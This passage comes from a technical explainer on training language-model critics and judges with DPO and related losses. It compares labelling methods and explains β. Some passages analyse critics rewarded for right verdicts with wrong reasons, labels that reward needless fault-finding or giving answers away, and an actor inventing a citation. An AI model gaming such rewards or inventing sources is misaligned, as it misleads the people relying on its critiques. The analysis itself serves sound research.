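This design needs a correct verdict for every item on every checklist. Wen and colleagues got theirs from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which wrote five critiques for each of about 110,000 answers. Two other models checked whether each explanation was correct and agreed with its verdict, and removed 11.3% of the material. Language models count badly, so when an item set a length constraint, a program measured the relevant passages and DeepSeek-R1 revised its critiques to match. Wen and colleagues then took the majority verdict on each item and dropped items where fewer than 75% of the critiques agreed.

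For each remaining item, they kept the explanation whose wording was most similar to the others. This favours the typical explanation, which may not be the best. Still, when they inspected 353 items by hand, 96.0% of the verdicts and 92.4% of the explanations were completely correct.

They used 60% of this data to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned critic then wrote ten critiques for each input in the other 40%, and they built at most one pair from each set of ten. If a critique got an item wrong and none of the other samples got it right, they had no correct version to replace it with, so they discarded the critique. Con-J uses hints to solve the same problem.

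Wen and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines the share of a class's items that the critic finds with how often it is right when it reports one. They averaged F1 over followed and violated constraints. The averaging matters because about three-quarters of the constraints in their four test sets were followed, so a critic that approved everything would be right most of the time. Across the four sets, F1 averages 0.819 with no preference training. It falls to 0.805 after DPO on whole critiques chosen by their agreement with the expert ones, and rises to 0.865 with the matched pairs. This is the strongest evidence so far that irrelevant differences between critiques harm training.

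When Wen and colleagues took the replacement segments from DeepSeek-R1 instead of the critic itself, the average was only 0.826. Only the preferred critiques then contained another model's writing, which may have given the critic an irrelevant difference to learn, much as the weaker teacher may have in the SFR-Judge experiment.

In the main comparison, IF-CRITIC narrowly beat Gemini-3-Pro, the best of the general models, with an average F1 of 0.866 against 0.857. Gemini was ahead on two of the four test sets, but IF-CRITIC is a small model that judges a whole checklist in one pass. People also compared the models' explanations for 300 checklist items. They preferred IF-CRITIC's explanations to DeepSeek-R1's more often than the reverse, by 7.7 percentage points, and rated them about level with those of OpenAI's o4-mini. Many of the comparisons were ties.

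Wen and colleagues then used the critic to score answers while training other models with reinforcement learning. With IF-CRITIC as the scorer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 51.4% to 58.8% on the third turn of a test of instruction-following in conversation. It reached only 52.6% when the larger QwQ-32B was the scorer, and each training step took three times as long.

Matched pairs require critiques that divide into separately labelled segments. A critique of the soldiers' answer has one verdict for the whole solution, so a developer would first have to label each step of the arithmetic to match pairs this way.

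### Repeating the process with made-up labels

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, use no human labels and repeat the process several times. They have a model answer a question, then write a slightly different question and a good answer to the new question. The second answer should be a poor reply to the original question, so they know which answer is meant to win before a judge sees the pair.

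They sample 15 judgments of each pair of answers, keep one right judgment at random, and discard the pair if none is right. They fine-tune the original model on the kept judgments, use the resulting model to generate the next round of judgments, and then fine-tune the original model again on those. This is SFT on right judgments only, whereas DPO would also train on the wrong ones.

Over five rounds, Llama-3-70B-Instruct improved from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench, a benchmark in which the model chooses between two answers. Two-thirds of that gain came in the first round. The score rose most in the Chat Hard category, from 58.9% to 84.2%, and in safety, from 69.2% to 91.5%. In reasoning it rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%. Agreement with people on another benchmark, MT-Bench, rose only slightly, from 77.8% to 78.9%.

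The labelling method may explain why the judge improved so much more on Chat Hard than on reasoning. Many Chat Hard questions test whether a judge notices that a polished answer has failed to follow its instructions, and a good answer to the wrong question fails in the same way. The method would rarely produce an answer like the one about the soldiers, which takes the right approach to the right question but gets the subtraction wrong.

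### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

All of these methods except IF-CRITIC's accept whatever reasons come with a right verdict, and a random choice between two answers is right half the time. Con-J's base model chose correctly on 63.4% of the maths problems. A crude model of this result is that on each attempt it either finds the error and chooses correctly, or misses the error and guesses. It would then find the error in 27% of attempts and guess right in another 37%, so 58% of its right verdicts would come with critiques that had missed the error.

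The pairs would still favour finding errors on average, because a critique that found the error would never end in a wrong verdict. But in most pairs both critiques would have missed the error, and training would reward a lucky guess. The real share of such pairs could be even higher, because problems on which the judge always finds the error yield only right verdicts and so, without hints, supply no pairs. Ratings are less vulnerable to this problem, because a random guess on a five-point scale is right only a fifth of the time.

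Ye and colleagues looked for this effect in Con-J. They used GPT-4o to score rationales from six versions of the judge, trained on between 2,000 and 64,000 pairs of maths judgments. Each rationale was scored from 1 to 5 for correctness and from 1 to 3 for consistency, meaning whether it supported the verdict that followed. As training went on and the verdicts became more accurate, the rationales became more correct but less consistent. Ye and colleagues suspect that labels for verdicts alone improve the judge's choices faster than its reasoning, and the crude model above predicts the same.

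GPT-4o can grade wrongly, so Ye and colleagues also had people score rationales. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, people and GPT-4o agreed at 0.65 on consistency and 0.44 on correctness, so the fall in consistency is the better supported of the two findings. Agreement on correctness was only 0.13 on problems where GPT-4o itself got the verdict wrong, which justifies their decision to leave those problems out of the study.

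Ye and colleagues give the soldiers' problem as one example of low consistency. GPT-4o gave Con-J's rationale 2 out of 5 for correctness. In the preprint, they comment that Con-J compared the two answers by their format, when the key difference was the calculation. The same rationale has a consistency score of 1 in the preprint and 2 in the published paper, so individual scores deserve little weight.

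When a rationale scored only 1 or 2 for consistency, Con-J's verdict was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% overall. A developer could therefore drop judgments with low scores before forming pairs, much as Wen and colleagues did by having two models check explanations against verdicts.

When Ye and colleagues gave Con-J's rationales to the untrained base model, it chose between answers more accurately, and rationales from better-trained versions of Con-J helped it more. This doesn't prove the reasoning was good, because a rationale can reveal the verdict, for example by describing answer 2 as more accurate, and the base model may simply have followed that verdict.

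Labels can also be wrong. In another of the preprint's examples, the question is what date falls 30 days before 12 August 2021, and the two answers are 13 July and 12 July. Counting back 12 days gives 31 July, and another 18 gives 13 July, so 13 July is right. Con-J chose it, but Ye and colleagues mark that choice as incorrect. If the training data contained such a label, every judgment in favour of the correct date would become the dispreferred half of a pair.

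SFR-Judge's verdicts seem to depend little on its critiques. Training on verdict-only pairs lets the judge answer without writing a critique. Wang and colleagues found that skipping the critique lowered the 8B model's accuracy at choosing between two answers by only about one point, from 81.0% to 80.1%. Ratings suffered more, with the correlation falling from 0.68 to 0.58. When the judge does write a critique for a choice, the reasons it gives may therefore be a poor guide to why it chose as it did.

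Wang and colleagues did not check whether each of the teacher's critiques agreed with its verdict before training on them. They argue, based on a later test, that this did no harm. In the test, called MetaCritique, GPT-4 breaks a critique into simple statements and decides whether each is true. Precision is the percentage of the statements that are true. Recall is the percentage of points from a reference critique, also written by GPT-4, that the judge's critique covers.

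| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 70B | 93.1 | 70.5 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 89.2 | 68.9 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 83.0 | 64.5 |
| Human critiques | 83.2 | 60.7 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 77.6 | 59.6 |

By this measure, about one in 14 of the largest judge's statements is false, and about one in six of the smallest judge's. These are good scores for critics whose training pairs were labelled by verdict alone, and they are evidence that such training doesn't make critiques worthless. But GPT-4 both graded the critiques and wrote the references, so the scores partly measure how closely the critiques resemble GPT-4's. Wang and colleagues make this point about a rival judge trained on GPT-4's output, whose recall was slightly higher than SFR-Judge's.

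The comparison also omits the models that SFR-Judge was trained from. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct may have written equally accurate critiques before any of this training, in which case DPO did not cause the accuracy. Precision is also a lenient measure, since a critique that only praised the clear layout of the soldiers' answer would score 100% because nothing in it is false. Recall would penalise that critique for not mentioning the missing subtraction, and even the 70B judge left out about three in ten of the reference points.

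The two studies are compatible because a judge can write mostly true statements that do not support its verdict, and MetaCritique was not designed to detect that. Ye and colleagues report that Con-J's rationales and verdicts both improved when they controlled the quality of the rationales, so the rationales seem worth labelling separately.

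## Pairs labelled by the quality or the effect of the critique

A critique can reach the correct verdict for bad reasons, so labelling pairs by verdict leaves the reasons mostly unchecked. Developers can instead have a person or a language model choose the better of two critiques, or have the actor revise its answer with each critique and prefer the one that leads to more improvement. The two methods often produce different labels, because a critique can read well without helping the actor fix its answer.

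### Teaching assistants choose

Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025), in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, collected teaching assistants' choices during ordinary marking in a Stanford probability course, over two terms with 330 and 289 students. For each student's answer, a teaching assistant saw two comments written by language models and could send one, edit one or write a new comment. The comments did not affect the grade.

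If the assistant sent one of the two suggested comments unchanged, that comment was paired as preferred over the other. If the assistant edited a comment or wrote a new one, the resulting text was paired as preferred over each of the two suggestions, which gave two pairs. After each assignment, the team ran DPO on the new pairs, about 1,400 on average, and used the updated model for the next assignment.

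The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the team had first fine-tuned on assistants' comments from earlier terms. It wrote one of the two suggestions and GPT-4o wrote the other. GPT-4o also read the student's work beforehand and listed what was right or wrong with it, so DPO mainly trained the smaller model to turn observations into a good comment, not to find errors.

The table shows which comments the assistants sent, in per cent. It omits the fourth round, when a formatting bug hid the students' equations from both models.

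| Round | Assistant's own | Trained model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (SFT only) | 71.2 | 12.5 | 16.3 |
| 2 (DPO) | 49.2 | 29.7 | 21.1 |
| 3 (DPO) | 68.9 | 16.3 | 14.8 |
| 5 (DPO) | 58.7 | 27.5 | 13.8 |

Assistants chose GPT-4o's comments more often than the trained model's before DPO, but this reversed afterwards. Each problem was marked by only one assistant and no problem appeared twice, so some of the change may be due to differences between assistants or problems. In most rounds, the assistants preferred their own words to either suggestion.

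Those habits affected the training data. Each comment a teaching assistant wrote produced two pairs, so in these rounds roughly 66% to 83% of the pairs compared a person's text with a model's. Such pairs can teach a critic to sound like a teaching assistant regardless of the student's mistake. That may be welcome here, since the team wanted comments to match the style of the course, but it makes the choices weaker evidence of which comment had better content.

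In a blind study, which gives better evidence, ten current and former course staff compared comments on answers held out from training. They preferred the DPO model's comment in 56.8% of cases and GPT-4o's in 40.2%, and found neither suitable in the rest. They also rated the DPO model's comments as more insightful, at 3.13 out of 5, against 2.79 for GPT-4o and 2.82 for the model trained with SFT alone. These differences are statistically significant. They described the DPO model's comments as more specific and encouraging, though sometimes wordy or awkward.

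The staff also said that the DPO comments gave more usable suggestions, but automatic grading gave the opposite result. Woodrow and colleagues had GPT-4o score comments from 0 to 1 on each item of a rubric. The DPO model scored highest for correctness (0.93, against 0.86 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for teachers) and positive tone (0.99, against 0.91 and 0.93), but lowest for suggesting an improvement (0.16, against 0.23 and 0.32). The rubric was designed for wrong answers and the team applied it to right ones too, which partly explains the low scores for suggestions but not why the DPO model's was the lowest.

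The team did not measure whether students learned more from the comments. The labels came from assistants who already knew the material, not from the students who had to use the comments.

### A model chooses

Few developers have staff to label critiques, so most use a language model. The cheapest method doesn't compare the critiques. *Retrieval is Not Enough* (2025), which trains a critic for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, always prefers the critique from a stronger model to the one from a weaker model. This assumes that the stronger model always writes the better critique. It also means that the two critiques in a pair come from different models, which produced a worse judge when Wang and colleagues tried it with SFR-Judge. *Critic-V* (2024), which trains a critic of answers about images, instead scores each critique, partly with GPT-4o, and forms pairs from the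 scores.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Self-Generated Critiques*, tested model-chosen labels most thoroughly in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*. They call the method Direct Preferences of Critique Optimization (DPCO) and use it as a baseline for their own method.

In DPCO, the critic writes four critiques of an answer, which form two pairs. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model, picks the better critique in each pair, given the question and the answer. Its instructions list six criteria: accuracy, clarity, constructiveness, objectivity, thoroughness and tone. It is instructed to focus on the suggestions for improvement and ignore length. For maths problems, it is also given the correct answer. The critic then trains on these choices with the standard DPO loss.

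Of the criteria, only accuracy depends directly on whether the critique is true. A critique of the soldiers' answer could miss the subtraction error and still do well on clarity, objectivity and tone if it praised the layout, politely asked for more explanation and gave three clear suggestions. Qwen has to weigh those criteria against accuracy, and the procedure doesn't check whether the advice works.

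### Testing the advice on the actor

Yu and colleagues therefore propose labelling a critique by its effect. They give the critique to the actor that wrote the answer, sample several revisions, and have a judge compare each revision with the original. The critique's utility is the share of revisions that the judge prefers, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{CU}(c) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j$$

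Here *M* is the number of revisions and *s*ⱼ is 1 if the judge prefers revision *j*, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The judge compares each revision with the original twice, in both orders, because models often favour whichever text comes first. With five revisions, the utility averages ten verdicts.

Suppose the actor revises the soldiers' answer five times with the critique that corrects the subtraction. Four revisions reach 475 metres and win in both orders, which gives eight points. The fifth repeats the wrong answer and ties in both orders, which gives one point. The utility is 9/10, or 0.9.

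All five revisions made with the critique that praises the layout keep the answer of 700 and add some explanation. The judge calls three of them ties with the original, prefers one to the original in both orders, and prefers the original to the last one in both orders. This gives 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 points and a utility of 0.5, so the two critiques can be ranked by utility without anyone reading them.

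A utility of 0.5 means that revisions are no better than the original answer on average. Actors can often improve an answer without any critique, so this score does not mean that the critique had no effect. When Yu and colleagues asked actors to revise answers without a critique, the judge preferred 72.6% of the revisions, again counting ties as half. A critic has to beat that figure to be worth consulting. The baseline matters less for training, because the actor's unaided ability to improve an answer is the same for every critique of it.

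### From utility to a training target

The method that Yu and colleagues propose, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), trains on the utilities directly. It starts from the formula for the ideal model, with utility as the reward. DPO compares two critiques so that the term log Z(*x*) cancels. RCO estimates that term from the sampled critiques, which lets it set a target for each critique separately:

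$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RCO}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{\pi(c_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_i|x)} - \left[\frac{\mathrm{CU}(c_i)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)\right]\right)^2, \qquad Z(x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{CU}(c_i)/\beta}$$

The expression in square brackets is the target for the critique's log-ratio, and the loss is the squared difference between the two. *N* is the number of critiques, which is four in the main experiment.

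Suppose the critic writes two more critiques of the soldiers' answer, with utilities of 0.5 and 0.3. With β = 0.1, the value Yu and colleagues use, log Z(*x*) is about 7.65. The targets are +1.35 for the critique that corrects the subtraction, −2.65 for both the praise and the new critique with utility 0.5, and −4.65 for the critique with utility 0.3. Training should make the useful critique about 3.9 times as likely as before, and the praise about 14 times less likely.

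The target margin between those two critiques is 4, the difference in utility divided by β. RCO stops pushing the critiques apart at that margin and pulls them back together if training overshoots. DPO would keep pushing them apart, because its label records only which critique is better. At a margin of 4, its gradient weight is still 0.040, or 80% of the starting value.

RCO also ignores differences that have no effect on revision. If all four critiques have a utility of 0.5, every target is zero, so the critic gets no signal to change. A model asked to choose between two of those critiques may still pick one for its tone, and DPCO will train on that choice.

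### The same five critics, trained both ways

Yu and colleagues collected 10,000 prompts from 14 datasets, covering dialogue, summarisation, question answering, maths and code. Four Llama models, the actors, each answered every prompt, giving 40,000 answers. RCO used 8,000 of these, spread evenly over tasks and actors. For each answer, the critic in training wrote four critiques, and the actor used each critique to write five revisions. Qwen-2.5-72B compared every revision with the original answer in both orders, giving 40 verdicts per answer and 320,000 per critic.

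They did this for five critics. Three started as general chat models. The other two, Auto-J and UltraCM, started as models that other teams had already trained to write critiques. For the test, the critics commented on answers to 2,500 new prompts, an actor used each critique to revise the answer once, and GPT-4 compared the revision with the original. One of the test actors, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, was not used in training. The table gives average utility, multiplied by 100.

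| Critic | Before training | DPCO | RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

DPCO helped the weakest critic a lot, left one unchanged and made the strongest one worse. After DPCO, all five critics scored between 72.3 and 74.2, about the same as actors with no critique (72.6). RCO improved every critic by at least five points, and the 8B model trained with it also outscored an untrained LLaMA-3-70B critic (82.2).

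DPCO did especially badly on maths, where it lowered utility for four of the five critics. LLaMA-2-13B fell the most, from 66.3 to 56.1. Qwen had the correct answers when it chose between critiques, which should have made it easier to tell whether a critique was right, so it either didn't use them or gave more weight to the other criteria.

RCO trains for utility, which partly explains its advantage on this measure. Benchmarks with known answers are a stricter test. The table gives the results, in per cent, with LLaMA-3-8B as the critic. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K contains school problems like the one about the soldiers, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects. The last column gives the critic's own accuracy on RewardBench.

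| | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 17.1 | 42.1 | 52.5 | – |
| Revised with no critique | 22.9 | 54.4 | 54.8 | – |
| Critic before training | 25.4 | 58.1 | 59.4 | 69.7 |
| DPCO | 21.9 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 65.6 |
| RCO | 32.3 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 77.6 |

Revisions made with the RCO critic are more often correct and more often preferred. Accuracy was higher with RCO than with DPCO for all five critics on all ten benchmarks that measure it. The improvement on RewardBench is more surprising, because RCO never trains the critic to choose between answers. DPCO lowered the RewardBench score for two of the five critics.

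The difference was also clear with the strongest actor, LLaMA-3-70B, which scored 87.5 when it revised its own answers without a critique. Critiques from the DPCO critics, which were trained on Qwen's choices, lowered its score to between 80.4 and 84.8. Critiques from the RCO critics raised it to between 89.1 and 93.6, so small critics can help a much larger actor.

### Critiques people liked and revisions they liked

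Yu and colleagues also had three doctoral students compare critiques of 200 answers, 40 from each task, and the revisions that LLaMA-2-7B made using those critiques. Each comparison was between the RCO version of LLaMA-3-8B and one of three other critics. All figures are percentages.

| RCO compared with | Critique: RCO better | Tie | Other better | Revision: RCO better | Tie | Other better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
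| Critic before training | 48.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 26.5 |
| DPCO | 38.0 | 32.5 | 29.5 | 47.5 | 25.5 | 27.0 |
| Untrained LLaMA-3-70B | 66.0 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 43.0 | 33.5 | 23.5 |

DPCO's critiques were the best liked of the three alternatives to RCO. RCO's lead over them was only 8.5 points, which could easily be chance with 200 answers. But on revisions, RCO led DPCO by 20.5 points, almost the same as its lead over the untrained critic (22.5) and the 70B model (19.5). DPCO made the critiques more appealing without improving the revisions.

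The evaluators also gave a main reason for each choice. The most common reason for preferring DPCO's critique to RCO's was thoroughness (44%). The most common reasons for preferring RCO's were its constructive advice (41%) and its accuracy (30%). Yu and colleagues add that DPCO's critiques tended to have fuller analysis but vaguer suggestions, and were sometimes wrong.

In two of the paper's case studies, the actor follows bad advice from the DPCO critic. In one, a user asked for a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish, and the actor first responded with a long list of vegetables. The critic correctly objected to the list but wrongly described koldskål as a sour soup with pickled vegetables, and the actor then wrote a recipe with pickled cabbage. In the other case, the question was what a steel rocking chair is made of. The critic advised adding evidence such as academic citations,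 and the actor cited a study that it appears to have invented. Yu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their argument, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

For maths, the evaluators preferred the revision from RCO's critique in 57.5% of cases and the one from DPCO's in 20%. For code, the figures were 67.5% and 15%. For dialogue, they slightly preferred DPCO's revisions, by 42.5% to 35%, whereas GPT-4 had heavily favoured RCO's with the same critics. Forty answers per task is a small sample, but the disagreement suggests that a model's judgement of a revision is less reliable when there is no correct answer to check it against.

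Another advantage of effect labels is that it seems easier to judge whether an answer has improved than which critique was better. Any two evaluators agreed on which revision was better in 73.5% to 79.5% of cases, but on which critique was better in 58.5% to 63%. McAleese and colleagues also had trouble getting raters to agree about critiques of code.

### Was it the labels or the loss?

It is tempting to conclude that DPO works badly on critiques and should give way to RCO. The experiment can't support that, because DPCO and RCO differ in both their labels and their loss:

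| | DPO loss | Squared-error loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's opinion of the critique | DPCO | Not run |
| Effect on revisions | Not run | RCO |

The simplest missing experiment would take the four critiques of each answer, pair the one with the highest utility with the one with the lowest, and run ordinary DPO on these pairs. The data already existed, but no such run appears in the main text or the appendices.

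The training data differ too. To give the two methods similar labelling budgets, Yu and colleagues trained DPCO on all 40,000 answers, which yielded 56,535 pairs after they removed invalid and inconsistent choices. DPCO made one pass through its pairs, while RCO made five through its 8,000 answers. The more varied data should, if anything, have favoured DPCO, but the repeated passes may have helped RCO.

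The loss could explain part of the gap. With four critiques per answer, RCO's target can make a critique at most four times as likely as before, which limits how much training changes the critic, while DPO has no such limit. If the DPCO critics got worse because training changed them too much, better labels alone would not have prevented this.

Other results, though, suggest that the labels matter. Yu and colleagues repeated RCO on LLaMA-3-8B with different models judging the revisions, which changed the labels but not the loss. Utility was 84.7 with GPT-4o as the judge and 77.5 with PairRM, a small model that is right only 54.2% of the time on RewardBench. The PairRM score was less than two points above that of the untrained critic. The squared-error loss therefore adds little when the labels are poor.

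RCO also works fairly well with a mediocre judge. When the untrained LLaMA-3-8B, which has an accuracy of 69.7% on RewardBench, judged the revisions itself, the trained critic still scored 82.6. DPCO reached 72.9 with a far stronger judge. This is the best evidence that having a model judge revisions is more useful than having it judge critiques, although the two runs also used different losses.

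DPO pairs built from estimated utilities are noisy. Suppose two critiques have true utilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and every revision clearly wins or loses. With five revisions each, the worse critique will score higher 14% of the time, and the two will tie another 21%. Developers could use more revisions, which takes more compute, or keep only pairs with a large difference in utility. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that five revisions may be too few.

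### DPO on comments that led authors to revise

RbtAct, Wu and colleagues' system for writing peer-review comments, comes closer to the missing experiment. It runs DPO on pairs of comments ranked by effect, but the actors are humans whose papers are under review. At many conferences, authors reply publicly to their reviewers, and the replies show which comments led them to change something.

The team used reviews and replies from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. GPT-5 split the reviews into individual points, matched each point to the part of the reply that addressed it, and sorted the replies into five categories. These ran from the most effective review points to the least: the author had made a concrete revision, set out a specific plan to revise, promised vaguely to revise, defended the paper without changing it, or deflected the point. In a manual check, GPT-5's categories were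 right 89% of the time.

In each of the 21,822 pairs, the preferred comment came from a more effective category than the dispreferred one. In 45.3% of the pairs, the preferred comment had led to a concrete revision, while the authors had rejected the other with a defence. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on review comments, then ran DPO on the pairs.

Three experienced reviewers rated comments on 50 papers from the following year's conference, on scales from 1 to 5:

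| | Actionable | Specific | Grounded in the paper | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbtAct | 3.46 | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| SFT only | 3.28 | 4.01 | 4.16 | 4.24 |
| GPT-5-chat | 3.38 | 4.04 | 4.35 | 4.47 |

DPO raised the actionability rating by 0.18, enough to pass GPT-5-chat, but barely changed the helpfulness rating. In direct comparisons on 105 papers, GPT-5-chat judged RbtAct's comment more actionable than the SFT model's in 65.7% of cases, and more actionable than its own in 57.1%. RbtAct's lead over the SFT model is probably real, but its lead over GPT-5-chat is small enough to be due to chance.

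So DPO can learn from effect labels, and the improvement came on the quality that the labels measured. The improvement was modest, and DPO may not account for all of it. Wu and colleagues also added an SFT term with λ = 0.1. If β was 0.1 as well, that term would have started with twice the weight of the DPO term, so further imitation of successful comments may have contributed. They did not train a version on pairs labelled by opinion, so their results do not show which kind of label works better.

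Both comments in a pair concern the same aspect of the same paper, but they usually raise different problems. An author can add a missing citation in a minute but may need months to address a comment that the main experiment doesn't support the conclusion, so the author defends the paper instead. The label would then favour the comment about the citation. Wu and colleagues report that their gains were not confined to minor issues, which is some reassurance. They also note that authors can make strategic promises in their replies, and that the trained model can suggest precise changes that are not feasible.

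### True criticisms with low utility

The same problem affects utility measured on a language model. A critique might correctly identify a gap in a proof that the actor cannot fill. The revisions then fail, and the critique gets a lower utility than one that fixed the notation. If developers train on that pair, the critic learns to favour criticisms that are easy to act on. This is reasonable if the critic's only job is to help that actor, but bad for a person who relies on the critic to decide whether the proof is sound.

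A critique's utility therefore depends on which actor uses it. Yu and colleagues' results with LLaMA-3-70B show that critics trained on weaker actors can still help a stronger one. They did not test whether an RCO critic helps people find more errors.

Correct answers cause a different problem. If the actor had answered 475 metres, the right critique would be that nothing is wrong. The actor would leave its answer alone, the judge would call each revision a tie, and the critique's utility would be 0.5. A needless request for more explanation could score higher if the judge favours longer answers. The labels then reward finding fault with good work, and the critic is penalised for a false alarm only if it leads the actor to make its answer worse. Yu and colleagues also instruct the critic to find problems in maths and question answering, which adds to the pressure to find fault.

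For code, developers can run tests instead of relying on a judge's taste. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie et al., 2025) reports that its trained critics raised the share of programs that pass. A revision that only adds comments to a working program doesn't improve its test result. However, tests don't show whether the critique was true. If a critique lists one real bug and three invented ones, the actor may fix the real bug, ignore the others and pass, and all four claims would be credited. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics* partly addresses this by also requiring the critique to identify a real weakness.

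A critic can also get high utility by solving the problem for the actor. "The answer is 475" is probably the most effective critique of the soldiers' answer, because the actor only has to copy it. A teaching assistant would reject that comment because the student would learn nothing from it. Comments also lose marks for giving the answer away under the rubric that Woodrow and colleagues used.

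## What β controls

β sets the price of leaving the reference model. In the RLHF objective, each unit of KL divergence costs β units of reward, so a small β makes large changes to the critic cheap and a large β makes them expensive.

This describes the model at the end of an ideal training run. Real runs stop after a limited number of steps, and by then a critic trained with a larger β may have moved further from the reference model than one trained with a smaller β. Researchers also sometimes state the direction of β's effect backwards.

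### The price in numbers

The ideal model multiplies each critique's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the reference model has a 0.2 probability of writing the critique that corrects the soldiers' subtraction and a 0.8 probability of writing the one that praises the layout. The correction has a reward of 1 and the praise has a reward of 0. Before rescaling, the praise keeps its weight of 0.8 because exp(0) is 1, and only the correction's weight changes.

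| β | Multiplier for the correction | Its new probability | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

At β = 1, a critic that wrote the correction 65% of the time would gain 0.45 in average reward but incur a divergence penalty of 0.47, so it would score lower than if it had not changed at all. At β = 0.5, the penalty for the same change is only 0.24, and 65% becomes the best rate.

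Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. In DPO, the labels determine the scale of the rewards through the Bradley–Terry model, in which a gap of 1 means raters choose the better critique 73% of the time. The ideal margin equals the reward gap divided by β, so the margins in the three rows above are 1, 2 and 10.

β also determines how large a margin must be before a pair loses most of its influence on training. Call a pair 90% settled when σ(β*m*), the model's probability for the labelled choice, reaches 0.9. This happens when β*m* is 2.2.

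| β | Margin at which a pair is 90% settled | Change in the odds between the two critiques |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 81 times |
| 0.1 | 22 | 3.5 billion times |
| 0.01 | 220 | about 10⁹⁵ times |

The odds in the last row are less extreme than they look, because they concern exact wordings. If the two critiques total 140 tokens, a margin of 220 requires the average token's probability to change by a factor of nearly five, which is still a drastic change to a model's writing.

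### Why β resembles a temperature

The ideal model has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics, with reward in place of negative energy and β in place of temperature. *TrustJudge* (2025), a paper about inconsistent verdicts from judges, accordingly calls β "the temperature parameter". The Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of a state in terms of its energy divided by the temperature. At high temperatures, differences in energy hardly matter, and at low temperatures the system is nearly always in its lowest-energy state.

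Calling β a temperature can mislead, because the DPO loss multiplies the log-ratios by β, whereas a temperature would divide them. A large β magnifies the differences between critiques when the loss is calculated, so smaller differences in the model are enough to reach the same loss.

β is also separate from the sampling temperature that developers choose when a model generates critiques. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each candidate token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results. It involves no reward and leaves the model's parameters alone.

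If each critique in the example were a single token, sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which Wang and colleagues used to generate judgments for SFR-Judge, would lower the probability of the correction from 0.20 to 0.12, because a low temperature shifts probability towards critiques that were already more likely. A low β raises the probability of the correction, because it shifts probability towards critiques with a higher reward. A very high sampling temperature makes all tokens equally likely, while a very high β leaves the model the same as the reference model.

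### Why the direction can reverse

A pair's gradient weight, βσ(−β*m*), starts at β/2, so under plain gradient descent the first step is 50 times as large at β = 0.5 as at β = 0.01. But as the margin *m* grows, the weight falls much sooner at the larger β.

A simple model shows how these effects combine. Train on one pair, with a learning rate at which each step adds exactly the gradient weight to the margin. At β = 0.1, for example, the first step adds 0.05. The margin then grows as follows:

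| Steps | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 22 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 46 | 44 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 69 | 218 |

After 100 steps, the largest β has moved the critic furthest, but after 100,000 steps the order is reversed. Because the order depends on the length of the run, a developer who compared the three values at 1,000 steps might wrongly conclude that 0.1 permits the most departure.

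Most developers use optimisers such as Adam rather than plain gradient descent. These divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the factor β in front of the gradient largely cancels. The early steps are then about the same size whatever β is, but β still affects how quickly a pair's weight falls as its margin grows. At a margin of 10, a pair keeps 1% of its initial weight at β = 0.5, 54% at β = 0.1 and 95% at β = 0.01. With Adam, a small β should therefore lead to more departure from the reference model much earlier in training than the table suggests.

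Fu and Xue (2026) claim the opposite effect for β in *TPMM-DPO*. They write that the policy, the model being trained, "may move too far away from the reference distribution" when β is large or the preference data are noisy. The claim about noise is reasonable, but the claim about β contradicts their description of it, a few sentences earlier, as the strength of the reference constraint. A stronger constraint should keep the model closer to the reference.

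The claim looks like a slip. It may refer to the early steps, which do grow with β, but the paper doesn't make that argument, and it would be a weak one for a set-up that uses AdamW, a variant of Adam. The paper also fixes β at 0.1, so its training runs don't test the claim.

In iterative DPO, developers train in rounds, and each round uses the model from the previous round as its new reference. If every round reached its ideal model under the same rewards, each would multiply the probabilities by exp(reward/β). Three rounds at β = 0.1 would then allow as much departure from the original model as one round at about 0.033. Keeping β constant across rounds therefore lets the critic move further from the original model with each round.

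### When every label is certain

The example above assumed that raters prefer the correction 73% of the time. Preference data for critics rarely include such a rate, because each pair usually has only one label. The preferred critique's observed win rate for that pair is then 100%.

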